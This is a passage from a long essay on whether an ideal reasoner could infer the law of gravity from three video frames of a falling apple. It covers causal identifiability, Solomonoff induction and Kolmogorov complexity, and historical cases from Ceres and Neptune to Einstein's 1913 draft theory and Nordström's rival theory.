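| Tails | Tails | Yes | No | No |
| Tails | Heads | No | No | Yes |
| Heads | Tails | No | Yes | Yes |
| Heads | Heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both worlds, someone who only watches sees half the treated patients recover and half the untreated ones. Even after a million patients, the observer would have no reason to think the treatment works. But if doctors treat everyone, half the patients recover in the first world and three quarters in the second. The extra quarter are the patients with tails and then heads, whom the treatment would cure but who normally never get it.

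The theorem covers causal models in general. Bareinboim and colleagues showed that the probability that two layers of a randomly drawn model coincide is zero. The layers for observation and intervention never coincide, because every model has another that fits the same observations but gives a different answer about some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also includes this result. Neither more computing power nor more data of the same kind would show which of the two models is correct.

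*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures, in bits, the information that watching leaves out. Suppose ten lamps are always all on or all off. One switches at random, and each of the others copies another lamp in the group, with no loops. There are 10⁹ possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes about thirty bits. Watching the lamps supplies none of those bits, however long it goes on. Someone who can hold each lamp off in turn and see which others always go dark with it can find the whole arrangement in only ten settings.

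A reasoner with a strong prior may not need certainty. If several causal explanations fit the observations, it can bet on the simplest. With the two coins, it would bet that the treatment does nothing, which is right in the first world and wrong in the second. It would do badly with the lamps, because nearly all of the billion arrangements are about equally complicated. Such bets are more promising for the fundamental laws of physics, which seem to be short and to hold everywhere. The theorem doesn't rule them out, because it concerns only what follows from observations without further assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who has worked out a system's mechanisms, as physicists have in Newtonian mechanics, can calculate what an intervention would do.

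### Richer scenes and other people's experiments

Several readers complained that titotal had chosen unusually bare pictures. Most videos of a falling apple also show shadows, trees, people or sky, and each of these narrows down what the world could be like.

Passive observation can be enough to find a law when the scene happens to suit it. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, more than a century before Cavendish's torsion-balance experiment, and his evidence came largely from the Moon and the planets, which nobody can move. The planets meet almost no friction, they are at very different distances from the Sun, and the Sun's pull on them far outweighs everything else. These conditions isolate gravity about as well as a designed experiment could. A webcam that watched the night sky for years might record enough to find the same law, but a few frames of an orchard would not.

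General relativity would be hard to infer from the night sky, though. One commenter argued that any picture of the stars contains the bending of light by gravity, which the theory predicts. But starlight that grazes the Sun bends by only 1.75 arcseconds. In a webcam image 60 degrees wide and 1,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about 216 arcseconds, so the shift is less than a hundredth of a pixel. The shift is largest for stars that appear beside the Sun, and the Sun's glare hides those stars except during a total eclipse. Mercury's orbit, the other early test, also took careful measurements.

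Another reply is that no real AI would have to start from three frames. An AI with internet access can read about general relativity and the results of the experiments that support it. titotal agrees that no real system would be anywhere near as constrained as the one in the thought experiment. Access to existing knowledge would make a system much more capable, but people still had to do the experiments it reads about, such as the one Cavendish ran in a shut room.

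### Pictures with no gravity behind them

Near the end of the post, titotal admitted to tricking readers by using two computer-generated pictures instead of photographs. The apple came from a computer-generated video and the grass from a project made with Blender, a 3D graphics program, and the code behind them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. Any reader who had found a way to derive general relativity from the pictures had therefore arrived at a law that played no part in making them.

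titotal concludes that a reasoner must take seriously any physics that someone could program. The makers of a simulation the size of a falling apple would have no reason to include general relativity, and titotal told one reader that the sensible choice would be a constant downward force, which looks identical and runs faster. Another reader thought that drawings were an even worse problem than simulations, because an animator can make an apple move in ways that follow no physics at all.

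In the best reply, a reader argued that apples and grass could not exist in a world of pure Newtonian mechanics, because both depend on chemistry and atoms would collapse under classical physics. The reader said a superintelligence could work out which sets of laws allow life, and would then favour quantum mechanics and general relativity before measuring anything. titotal answered that the post had just shown an apple and some grass that needed neither theory, because they were simulated and a programmer can make a simulation obey any rules.

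The reader replied that a program able to draw a convincing apple is much more complicated than the laws of physics, so a reasoner that prefers short descriptions should still prefer the hypothesis that the apple is real. As stated, the comparison is unfair to the program, because the laws alone do not produce the picture either. A complete hypothesis also needs bridge rules that lead from the laws to this apple in front of this camera. A rendered apple is also evidence about whoever rendered it, though using that evidence requires reasoning about a world outside the simulation.

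The argument from chemistry has some force for a reasoner that already believes the apple is real and made of charged particles. But the pictures show only a red lump that holds together, which a simpler physics of hard balls and springs could produce. Even a reasoner that accepted the argument would infer quantum mechanics from it, not general relativity, because quantum atoms would hold an apple together just as well if gravity followed Newton's law exactly.

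## How many bits the laws need and what three frames supply

One reader answered titotal by comparing file sizes. The reader guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, and so would quantum field theory, the framework physicists use for particles and every force except gravity. Images can supply a couple of megabytes, and the reader argued that a thousand times more data than the laws take up would be more than an ideal reasoner needed. But a complete hypothesis may be much longer than its laws, and most of the megabytes may have no bearing on gravity.

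### Complexity and the universal prior

Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a universal machine U, meaning a computer that can run any program. For a string of symbols x:

K(x) = length in bits of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two numbers of a thousand digits each. One short line of code can print a thousand 9s, but a program that prints a random number usually has to contain the number, which takes about 3,300 bits. They also define a conditional version, K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when the machine can also read y. In *That Alien Message*, y is the science the humans already know when they see the grids.

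The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of 2⁻ᴷ. Rathmanner and Hutter reach nearly the same prior from coin tosses, without building in a preference for simplicity. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each bit of a program and runs the result. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴸ, so outputs that have a short program are far more likely than outputs that don't.

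### The error bound

*New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* traces the first limit on this predictor's errors to Solomonoff, 14 years after the original proposal. At each step the predictor gives some probability q that the next bit is a 1, while the true source of the data gives it the probability p. If K is the complexity of the true source, then:

expected total of (q − p)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.35 K

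*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the limit as half of −ln P, where P is the prior weight of the true source. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) puts −ln P at roughly K ln 2.

The proof starts from the prior, which gives the true source a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor's probability for any stretch of data is at least 2⁻ᴷ times the true probability. However long the data are, the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's is at most K bits, or K ln 2 in natural logarithms. Each step adds at least 2(q − p)² to the natural logarithm on average, so the expected sum of the squares (q − p)² is at most half of K ln 2.

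*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an even simpler argument for a deterministic source. Each time the predictor guesses a bit wrongly, it has given the true bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability starts at 1 and can't fall below 2⁻ᴷ, so the predictor makes at most K wrong guesses, even if the data never end.

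This guarantee is very strong for an endless stream of data but weak for three frames. Suppose the laws and bridge rules together take 8 million bits, or one megabyte. The bound is then about 2.8 million. The squared error on a single bit can't exceed 1, so the predictor could get the first 2.8 million bits completely wrong without violating the theorem. Three frames of webcam video, compressed to 50 kilobytes each, contain only 1.2 million bits.

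Uncompressed video helps a little. A frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. A predictor that gave even odds on every bit would have a squared error of one quarter on each, and would stay within the bound for a frame and a half. Over three frames, the theorem requires a predictor to do better than that. But it can do so by predicting that each frame will nearly repeat the one before, which requires no knowledge of physics.

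The theorem is also about prediction, and good prediction doesn't require finding the true law. If Newton's program and Einstein's program produce the same pictures, the predictor's weighted vote can forecast them perfectly without ever determining which theory is true.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the predictor's probability for the correct next bit approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function, because some programs follow the true pattern up to a certain point and then depart from it. If that point has a short description, such as "the 2¹⁰⁰th bit", the program is short too, and it keeps its weight until the point has passed.

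### The choice of machine

All of these numbers depend on U. Any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter, a program that translates the other machine's code. A string's complexity on two machines can therefore differ by at most the length of an interpreter, a result called the invariance theorem. This fixed number of bits is negligible for a long enough stream of data, but it may change the answer for only three frames.

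Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the theorem assumes the two machines are chosen before the sequence. If the sequence is already given, the difference between two machines "can be literally anything". Rathmanner and Hutter grant that any string, however complicated, has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. They regard such machines as unnatural because the string must be built into them, and they would admit only "natural" machines, which have a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine. But they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on the reference. They add that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, which may be easier to argue about.

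According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), if two machines never differ by more than c bits, switching between them changes the prior weight of a hypothesis by a factor of at most 4ᶜ. Even a 100-byte interpreter makes c equal to 800, which allows a factor of about 10⁴⁸¹. The weights that sensible machines give gravity would surely differ by much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

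Researchers have proposed different ways to handle the choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends that everyone settle on one machine as a Schelling point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it. *Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts as predictions only those that hold for every machine. The theory then still predicts another 1 after a long enough run of 1s, but it doesn't determine which law of gravity leads after three frames. Averaging over all machines doesn't remove the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such averages produce exactly the same class of priors, so choosing a machine becomes choosing weights for the average.

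### Why no computer can be the ideal predictor

Sterkenburg also retells the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument that no computer program can learn to predict every computable sequence, meaning every sequence that a program can generate. Given any predictor program, a second program can run it and, at each step, output the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit more than even odds.

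The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff's predictor, but only because no computer can run it. A computer can produce a series of approximations that converge on the right probability, but no one can ever tell how close the latest one is.

Yudkowsky uses the ideal as a ceiling. Sterkenburg objects that it gives little guidance about anything that falls short of it. With a suitable choice of universal machine, any working prediction program counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. We therefore can't predict what a superintelligence would conclude from three frames just from knowing that it is an approximation, because its conclusions depend on its particular biases.

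### The cost of locating the observer

A critic first replied to the reader who compared file sizes that the laws take up relatively few of the bits. A hypothesis that includes Newtonian gravity must also specify a camera taking a picture on an Earth-sized planet that has apples. The critic expected an ideal reasoner to prefer hypotheses with more complicated laws than Newton's and simpler bridge rules. The reader then allowed a megabyte for the bridge rules, which is where the 8 million bits in the example above come from, and some further data for local conditions. The reader thought a gigabyte of video might be enough to find the laws and that an estimate of a terabyte would be baffling.

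*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) treats the same problem formally, starting from a very short theory. Writing the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) produces a string that contains every finite pattern, including a digital film of our whole universe from beginning to end. A program of a few lines can print this string, so in a sense those few lines describe everything. But the string is useless for prediction without the address of our universe within it, and that address would be about as long as the film.

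Hutter therefore counts two lengths. One belongs to the program q that generates the universe, with its laws and initial conditions. The other belongs to the program s that extracts an observer's data from that universe, and the model observer is a video camera. Among the pairs that reproduce the data so far, Hutter selects the one for which

Length(q) + Length(s)

is smallest. The program s does the work of the bridge rules.

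For a universe like ours, the address is very short. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed. If q generates them in a definite order, 75 bits are enough to pick out the Sun. Three more pick out the Earth from eight planets, and another 33 pick out one person from seven billion. Using coordinates instead, it takes about 370 bits to specify one cubic millimetre of the observable universe and one millisecond of its history.

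Hutter estimates that a program for gravity and the Standard Model, the theory of all known particles and the other forces, would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. The shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 2,000 bytes. Both figures are quick guesses, but the smaller one is close to the reader's kilobyte.

This is a good answer to the objection about the planet and its apples if the universe contains no chance. The laws and initial conditions would produce the planet, the apples and the camera, and the bridge rules would only have to locate the camera and read its file. But Hutter's figures leave out chance, and quantum theory gives only probabilities. The same laws and initial conditions can therefore lead to many different histories, hardly any of which include this orchard, so there is no fixed list of stars for a 75-bit number to index.

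Hutter's fuller formula has a third term for this, |log₂ P|, where P is the probability the theory assigns to what the observer saw. Hutter concedes that for quantum theories the term adds "huge additive constants". These constants would disappear only if a short program produced the apparent randomness and somebody found it.

The full description of a video is much longer than a kilobyte, and its total length is the same whether the details of the scene go into the bridge rules or into the improbability of the data. The comparison of file sizes therefore leaves out most of that length.

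Most of these bits cancel out when we compare two laws. Hutter completes a partial theory by attaching a table of all the data it fails to predict. If two theories fail on the same data, their tables are identical, so only the lengths of the theories matter. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories need the same number of extra bits to account for the orchard, the camera and the quantum noise.

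They also take exactly as many bits under a theory consisting only of the rule that objects accelerate downwards at a constant rate. That theory leaves the same table and is shorter than Newton's or Einstein's, which both need a planet's mass and radius to derive the acceleration that the simple rule states outright. Hutter's criterion therefore selects neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's on the apple alone.

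A law of gravitation is worth the bits needed to state it when it also shortens the description of something else. Hutter gives the example of the astronomical tables available in 1600. Putting the Sun at the centre simplifies the motions of the planets but adds a step to convert them back to the view from Earth. The Sun-centred theory is better only if the simplification saves more bits than the conversion adds, or if the theory gets more of the tables right.

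### The three-frame calculation

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and that one metre fills a frame 480 pixels tall. The second difference of the apple's three positions is then:

x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁ = g × Δt² = 9.81 / 900 metres ≈ 10.9 millimetres ≈ 5.2 pixels

If each position has an independent error of one pixel, the second difference has an error of √(1 + 4 + 1), or about 2.4 pixels, which is nearly half the quantity being measured. A reasoner might locate the apple to a tenth of a pixel by fitting its whole outline, which would reduce the uncertainty to about 5%.

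These errors also determine how many bits the frames supply. Suppose the reasoner initially considers every acceleration from −480 to 480 pixels per frame squared equally likely.

| Error in each position | Error in the second difference | Uncertainty in g | Bits gained about the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 2.4 pixels | 47% | 6.6 |
| 0.1 pixel | 0.24 pixels | 4.7% | 9.9 |

Three uncompressed frames contain about 22 million bits of data, but at most ten bits of information about the apple's acceleration. Even that much assumes the reasoner has been told the scale of the picture and the time between frames. The rest of the data may carry information about shapes, light and the camera, as Marcello argued.

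None of the ten bits helps to choose between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Over a fall of height h, the relativistic correction to the distance is a fraction of order gh/c², where c is the speed of light. For one metre this is about 10⁻¹⁶, which moves the apple by a fifteenth of the width of a proton, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of a pixel.

With errors of a tenth of a pixel, a frame taken at the end of the fall would provide on average about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ bits of evidence between the two theories, so the likelihood ratio is effectively 1. A camera recording such a frame thirty times a second would need about five million billion years to collect one bit, even if its errors were perfectly independent and everything else about the scene were known exactly.

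Only the prior then distinguishes Einstein's theory from Newton's. If Einstein's takes 100 bits more to write down, the odds against it are 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 both before and after the video.

### Is relativity simpler than Newton's theory?

titotal thinks it obvious that Newton's theory is simpler. It takes far fewer symbols to write down, it is easier to compute, and it doesn't require spacetime to curve. Someone who programmed a falling apple would need fewer lines for Newton than for Einstein.

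A reader objected that titotal was treating Newton as the default without giving a reason. Einstein's field equation is also short:

R_μν − ½ R g_μν + Λ g_μν = κ T_μν

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime, and the right side describes the matter and energy in it. titotal replied that the equation gets ugly once you write out the terms. This is true, since the one line stands for ten equations and R_μν abbreviates a long combination of derivatives. But F = Gm₁m₂/r² is an abbreviation too, because it assumes that r is a Euclidean distance and F has no meaning without a separate law of motion. The number of symbols on the page therefore mainly reflects how much the reader has already learned.

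The same reader suspected titotal of counting the complexity of curved space but not that of flat space. A superintelligence that had spent lifetimes on geometry would find curved spaces as familiar as we find flat ones. It might see flatness as an extra assumption, which general relativity does without. This seems to me a fair criticism of symbol counting, but it doesn't show that general relativity is the simpler theory, since stating that the curvature is zero takes very few bits.

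Whether Newton's theory takes fewer bits to state than general relativity depends on the machine. Newton's is shorter on a machine whose basic instructions handle vectors in flat space, but the difference shrinks or disappears on one built for the calculus of curved spaces.

The two also disagreed about whether running time should count. The reader thought titotal had confused a simplicity prior, which depends only on a program's length, with a speed prior, which also penalises slow programs. Programmers store positions to a limited number of digits because they have to, and nobody concludes from this that space comes in steps. Physicists admire quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds nuclei together, for its short equation, even though they don't know how to compute all its consequences.

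A speed prior has the advantage that a computer can calculate it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* covers a version that penalizes doubling a program's running time as much as adding one bit to its length. Under that version, a program for relativity that ran a million times more slowly than Newton's would be penalized by only about 20 bits, so speed alone does little to settle the dispute over gravity.

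Speed matters far more for quantum theory, because the time an ordinary computer needs for an exact simulation roughly doubles with each added particle, and an apple contains about 10²⁵ atoms. Another commenter therefore expected a reasoner with limited computing power to use an approximation that needs less computation, such as the classical equations of electromagnetism with an arbitrary cut-off to keep the energy of light finite.

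The reader's defence of short equations has a weak point, however. Solomonoff's scheme gives weight to programs that output the data, and an equation outputs nothing until a program solves it. Hutter estimates that gravity and the Standard Model take about three pages as axioms but about ten as a program. If one general-purpose solver can handle both Newton's equations and Einstein's, its length cancels when the two are compared, but nobody in the exchange checked whether one can.

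titotal and the reader came closest to agreement on the role of background knowledge. titotal conceded that general relativity could be the simpler theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew, including the evidence that light has the same speed for every observer. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with that evidence. The reader agreed that general relativity is much more natural for a reasoner that already has special relativity, and deliberately did not defend the claim about three frames. A reasoner with three frames of an apple has no measurement of the speed of light, so titotal's concession doesn't support that claim.

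Hutter uses a counting argument to explain why a shorter theory should be more probable. He supposes that our universe is a random pick from all programs of up to L bits. A program of l bits can have any amount of unread padding at its end, so about 2ᴸ⁻ˡ of the programs in the pool do exactly what it does. Most of the programs that fit the data so far therefore behave like the shortest one.

Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory supports any such preference. The long-run guarantee comes from giving every computable source some weight, so it still holds if the weights favour something other than brevity. Hutter's argument gives a reason to favour brevity, but only to someone who accepts that universes are random programs and has already chosen the machine that runs them.

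### What a count would involve

Counting the bits under an agreed encoding would settle most of this. Hutter proposed such a count for a different pair, the Standard Model with gravity versus string theory. String theory needs extra bits to pick out our universe from its many solutions. Hutter thought the count would take "a major effort" and be worth it. The reader who compared file sizes wanted to do the same for the apple, but decided it was too much work.

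Comparing Newton's theory with Einstein's should be a smaller job. Someone would choose a machine before looking at either theory, then write each theory as a program that takes the same starting conditions and prints the same table of falls to the same number of digits. They would shorten both programs as far as possible, then repeat this on several other machines. If one theory's program was thousands of bits shorter every time, and the interpreters between the machines took only a few hundred bits, the prior would clearly favour that theory. If which program was shorter changed from machine to machine, the answer to which theory is simpler would depend only on the choice of encoding.

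The count could never be quite final, because no general method can find the shortest program. Someone might always write a shorter one and reverse a narrow result.

The size of the gap also affects whether a machine that searches programs in order of length could have both Newton's and Einstein's theories "under direct consideration", as Yudkowsky put it. If Einstein's program were 30 bits longer than Newton's, the machine would have to examine roughly a billion times as many programs to reach it, which a fast enough machine could do. If it were 300 bits longer, the factor would be about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and the machine would need a better search method.

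## What scientists have inferred from scant data

A few scientists have learned a great deal from very little data, though no scientist searches through theories in order of length. How much these few learned depended mostly on what they already knew.

### Ceres

On 1 January 1801, the astronomer Giuseppe Piazzi discovered Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. He followed it until 11 February, when illness, bad weather and the approaching Sun stopped him. Ceres moved only three degrees across the sky in those 41 days, and astronomers had to work out where it would reappear many months later. According to MacTutor's history of mathematics page *The Missing Planet*, Johann Karl Burckhardt calculated an orbit from Piazzi's observations. Nobody found Ceres where his orbit predicted, and several astronomers began to doubt that it existed.

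The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, then 24, succeeded with the same observations. Under Kepler's laws, a planet moves round the Sun in an ellipse, and six numbers describe its motion completely. Two give the ellipse's size and shape, three its orientation, and one the planet's position at a chosen time. Each sighting supplies two angles but no distance, so three sightings supply six numbers, just enough to fix the six unknowns. According to *200 years of least squares method* (Abdulle and Wanner, 2002), Gauss started with the sightings of 2 January, 22 January and 11 February. He then repeated the calculation with other dates and checked each orbit against the rest of Piazzi's 19 observations. On 7 December, Franz Xaver von Zach found Ceres where Gauss had predicted. *Statistical and Numerical Study of Asteroid Orbital Uncertainty* (2013) puts the error at less than a tenth of a degree.

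If each angle was accurate to about five arcseconds (each 1/3,600 of a degree), the three sightings contained only about a hundred bits. They were enough because Gauss already knew the law. In his 1809 preface, translated in MacTutor's *Theory of the Motion of the Heavenly Bodies Moving about the Sun*, he credits the law to Kepler and Newton, and notes that Kepler could draw on Tycho Brahe's long series of observations of all the planets.

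Three sightings alone could not have tested the law, because six adjustable numbers will fit almost any six measurements. Piazzi's other observations and the recovery in December provided the test. Similarly, checking that the apple's acceleration is constant takes a fourth frame.

Knowing the law of gravity doesn't always let astronomers determine an orbit from a short run of observations. In 1844 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier studied a comet observed for four months in 1770. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes his conclusion that a family of orbits fitted the sightings. In one of them, the comet might later have hit Jupiter.

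### Neptune and Vulcan

Le Verrier soon turned to a harder problem, the orbit of Uranus. William Herschel had discovered the planet in 1781, and astronomers later realised that others had recorded it as a star as early as 1690. No orbit fitted all these observations, and by the 1840s Uranus was well away from its predicted position. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the explanations astronomers considered. The old observations might be inaccurate, a comet might have struck Uranus, a thin medium might be slowing it, or it might have a massive moon. Otherwise, either gravity departed from Newton's law at that distance from the Sun or an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus.

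Le Verrier used 262 modern observations as well as the old ones. He would consider changing the law of gravity only as a last resort, because earlier proposals of this kind had always been abandoned after closer study, so he worked from the hypothesis of an unseen planet. A planet further out pulls Uranus forward while Uranus is catching up with it and backward once Uranus has passed, so the timing of the change shows the planet's direction. Its distance is much harder to infer, because a heavy planet far away has nearly the same effect as a lighter one closer in. Le Verrier therefore started from the Titius-Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, which put the next one at about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

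Le Verrier sent his predicted position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September 1846, the night the letter arrived, Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune 52 arcminutes (just under one degree) from that position. A random guess along the band of sky where the planets move would come that close about once in 200 tries, so the result provided between seven and eight bits of evidence that Le Verrier had not just been lucky.

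The orbit he had calculated was much less accurate. He gave Neptune's average distance from the Sun as 36.15 times the Earth's and said it could not be below 35.04, but the true figure is 30.11. He also gave the planet twice its actual mass. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident". Krajnović explains that the calculated orbit came close to the real one around the time of the discovery. The data constrained Neptune's direction much better than its distance. The English mathematician John Couch Adams, working independently but also starting from the Titius-Bode rule, made similar errors. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue for an undiscovered ninth planet, takes these errors as the standard for such predictions.

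In 1859 Le Verrier found that Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves round the Sun faster than he could explain. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (2024) gives the observed motion as 5,599 arcseconds a century. About 5,000 of these come from the slow turning of the Earth's axis, and the other planets cause about 530 more. titotal gives Le Verrier's figure for the unexplained part as 38 arcseconds. According to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb raised it to 43 in 1882, using better data and calculations.

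Le Verrier reasoned as he had with Uranus and proposed a planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing the planet that same year, and the press named it Vulcan, but nobody could find it again. The planet does not exist, and the error this time was in Newton's law of gravity.

Astronomers could not tell from the shift in Mercury's perihelion alone whether they had missed some matter or had the wrong law of gravity, because either could produce the same shift. Asaph Hall showed that gravity would account for it if the force fell with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. But the same exponent would also turn the Moon's orbit by about 140 arcseconds a century, and Ernest Brown's work on the Moon ruled that out in 1903.

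Le Verrier had good reason to expect Vulcan. Unseen matter had just explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, so it was a more plausible explanation for Mercury's than it would have been twenty years earlier. A superintelligence with the same records might have listed more alternatives and tested them against more orbits, but it too would have had reason to favour unseen matter until people searched and found none.

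### The evidence Einstein had

Albert Einstein had three main pieces of evidence for general relativity by 1915. The first was that bodies of every material fall at the same rate, so the mass that resists acceleration (inertial mass) equals the mass that gravity acts on (gravitational mass). The physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in 20 million by 1890. The second was special relativity, which physicists had reached through experiments on light and electricity. It conflicts with Newton's assumption that gravity acts instantly. The third was that Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein also required any new theory to agree with Newton's wherever Newton's worked, which let him use two centuries of astronomy without analysing it again.

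In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein looked for a character that the known laws of physics had in common and inferred what law of gravity would share it. On this account, Einstein used Mercury's orbit only to verify the result. Yudkowsky adds that Einstein spent years in armchair reasoning without making any mistake that "would have required further experimental evidence to pull him back on track".

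*Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) uses a surviving manuscript to show that the history is less tidy. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of general relativity, which historians call the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"). Einstein and his friend Michele Besso then used it to calculate the motion of Mercury's perihelion. Their first answer was 1,821 arcseconds a century, and Einstein wrote beside it that he had checked it independently. They had used a mass for the Sun ten times too large, and because the formula squares the mass, their answer was a hundred times too large. The draft theory's correct prediction was 18 arcseconds a century.

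Einstein and Besso checked whether the Sun's rotation could explain the missing 25 or so arcseconds, but its effect was tiny and in the wrong direction. Einstein said nothing publicly about the 18-arcsecond result and worked on the draft theory for two more years. In November 1915 he adopted new equations, which gave 43 arcseconds, close to the astronomers' figure of 45 ± 5. He later listed the 18-arcsecond result among his reasons for abandoning the draft theory.

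Yudkowsky is right that Einstein needed no new experiment between 1913 and 1915. But Einstein made a serious mistake in his 1913 draft equations, and a measurement of Mercury's orbit that he already had helped him correct it. He also had theoretical reasons for giving up the draft, so he might have found the final equations without that measurement.

### Nordström's rival theory

The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström found a simpler way to fit gravity into special relativity. Newton's theory can describe gravity with a single number at each point in space, called the potential. Nordström also used one number, where Einstein's draft needed ten, but he changed its equation so that gravity spreads at the speed of light.

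Einstein at first thought he could rule out every theory of Nordström's type. He argued that in these theories, light trapped between mirrors would weigh three times as much in one arrangement of the mirrors as in another. Someone could therefore gain energy from nothing by lifting the light when it weighed less and lowering it when it weighed more. But when Nordström visited Einstein in Zurich in June 1913, they found an answer to this objection, and Nordström published a corrected theory that summer.

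Weinstein (2012), in *The Einstein-Nordström Theory*, describes the four conditions that Einstein set for any theory of gravity in a lecture that September:

- It must conserve energy and momentum.
- Inertial and gravitational mass must be equal for an isolated system.
- It must obey special relativity.
- Observable laws must not depend on the absolute size of the potential.

Nordström's corrected theory met all four conditions. Einstein called it more natural than his own, though he objected that it did not explain inertia as an effect of other bodies. In 1914 he and Adriaan Fokker showed that it could also be written as a theory of curved spacetime. A brilliant reasoner who had only these conditions and a preference for simplicity would have had good reason to choose Nordström's theory.

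The theory is wrong, however. It predicts that starlight passes the Sun without bending. For Mercury, physicists can compare theories using two numbers, γ and β, both of which equal 1 in general relativity. *Conformal transformations and Nordström's scalar theory of gravity* (2010) gives γ = −1 and β = ½ for Nordström's. The standard formula is then:

shift ÷ general relativity's shift = (2 + 2γ − β) / 3 = (2 − 2 − ½) / 3 = −1/6

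Mercury's perihelion should therefore move backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century. *On the emergence of Lorentzian signature and scalar gravity* (2008) notes that both the size and the direction are wrong.

| Theory | Unexplained shift of Mercury's perihelion (arcseconds a century) | Bending of starlight at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nordström, 1913 | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein's draft, 1913 | 18 | 0.83 |
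| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 1.75 |
| Modern measurements | 43 | 1.75 |

Weinstein writes that in 1913 and 1914 nobody could choose between Nordström's theory and Einstein's draft on empirical grounds. Neither explained Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had not yet measured the bending of starlight. Einstein was urging them to try during the eclipse of 1914, but an accurate result would have contradicted both theories.

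Mercury's orbit became much stronger evidence once one theory gave the right number. If the ±5 is a standard error and nothing else affects Mercury, the observed 45 provides about 21 bits of evidence for general relativity over Einstein's draft, and about 78 bits over Nordström's theory. But the search for Vulcan had shown how easily astronomers could attribute the shift to unseen matter. If a reasoner allows just a 1% chance that such matter adds a shift, and considers any amount up to 100 arcseconds equally likely, the evidence against either rival falls to between nine and ten bits, which is still odds of about 700 to 1. A measurement of starlight would be valuable because its result would be harder to attribute to matter too faint to see.

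### Did finding the theory justify believing it?

In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington led expeditions to measure the bending of starlight during an eclipse. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the results disagreed with his theory. In Yudkowsky's version, Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct.

*Einstein's Arrogance* defends this confidence by arguing that singling out a theory takes most of the evidence needed to believe it. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein probably had far more evidence than an ideal reasoner would have needed, because people use evidence inefficiently.

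But Einstein had also been confident in January 1914, when he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that he trusted his draft theory. That theory was wrong, though he had singled it out from all possible equations using nearly the same evidence he had in 1915. Nordström had also singled out a theory using much of the same evidence. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the 1915 theory being correct, which Einstein could not have known in advance.

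The evidence had brought Einstein close to the truth. His draft theory already described gravity by the same ten numbers as general relativity, and only the equations that linked them to matter had to change. But the two theories differ by 25 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion and by a factor of two in how much the Sun bends starlight, so the draft got both wrong. Later theorems single out general relativity, but only for someone who already accepts their assumptions.

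Yudkowsky argues in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein was not merely lucky, because the space of theories is too large for pure chance and Einstein succeeded several times in a row. This answers the objection that Einstein guessed blindly. It is less convincing against the objection that his principles narrowed the field to a few candidates and he picked the right one by luck, since picking correctly among four candidates takes only two bits of information.

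Elegance has misled people often enough to be a poor substitute for those last bits. The Titius-Bode rule gives planetary distances as 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ, in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. It put Uranus at 19.6, close to the true 19.2, and predicted a body at 2.8, where Ceres was found at 2.77. But it put Neptune at 38.8, almost 30% too far. In 1801 the philosopher Georg Hegel derived a different spacing from a series of numbers in Plato, after replacing an 8 with a 16, and concluded that no planet was missing between Mars and Jupiter. Piazzi had already discovered Ceres there that January. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, gives the example of J. J. Thomson's "plum pudding" atom, a sphere of positive charge with electrons scattered through it. It was simple and matched what people knew at the time, but experiments soon showed it was wrong.

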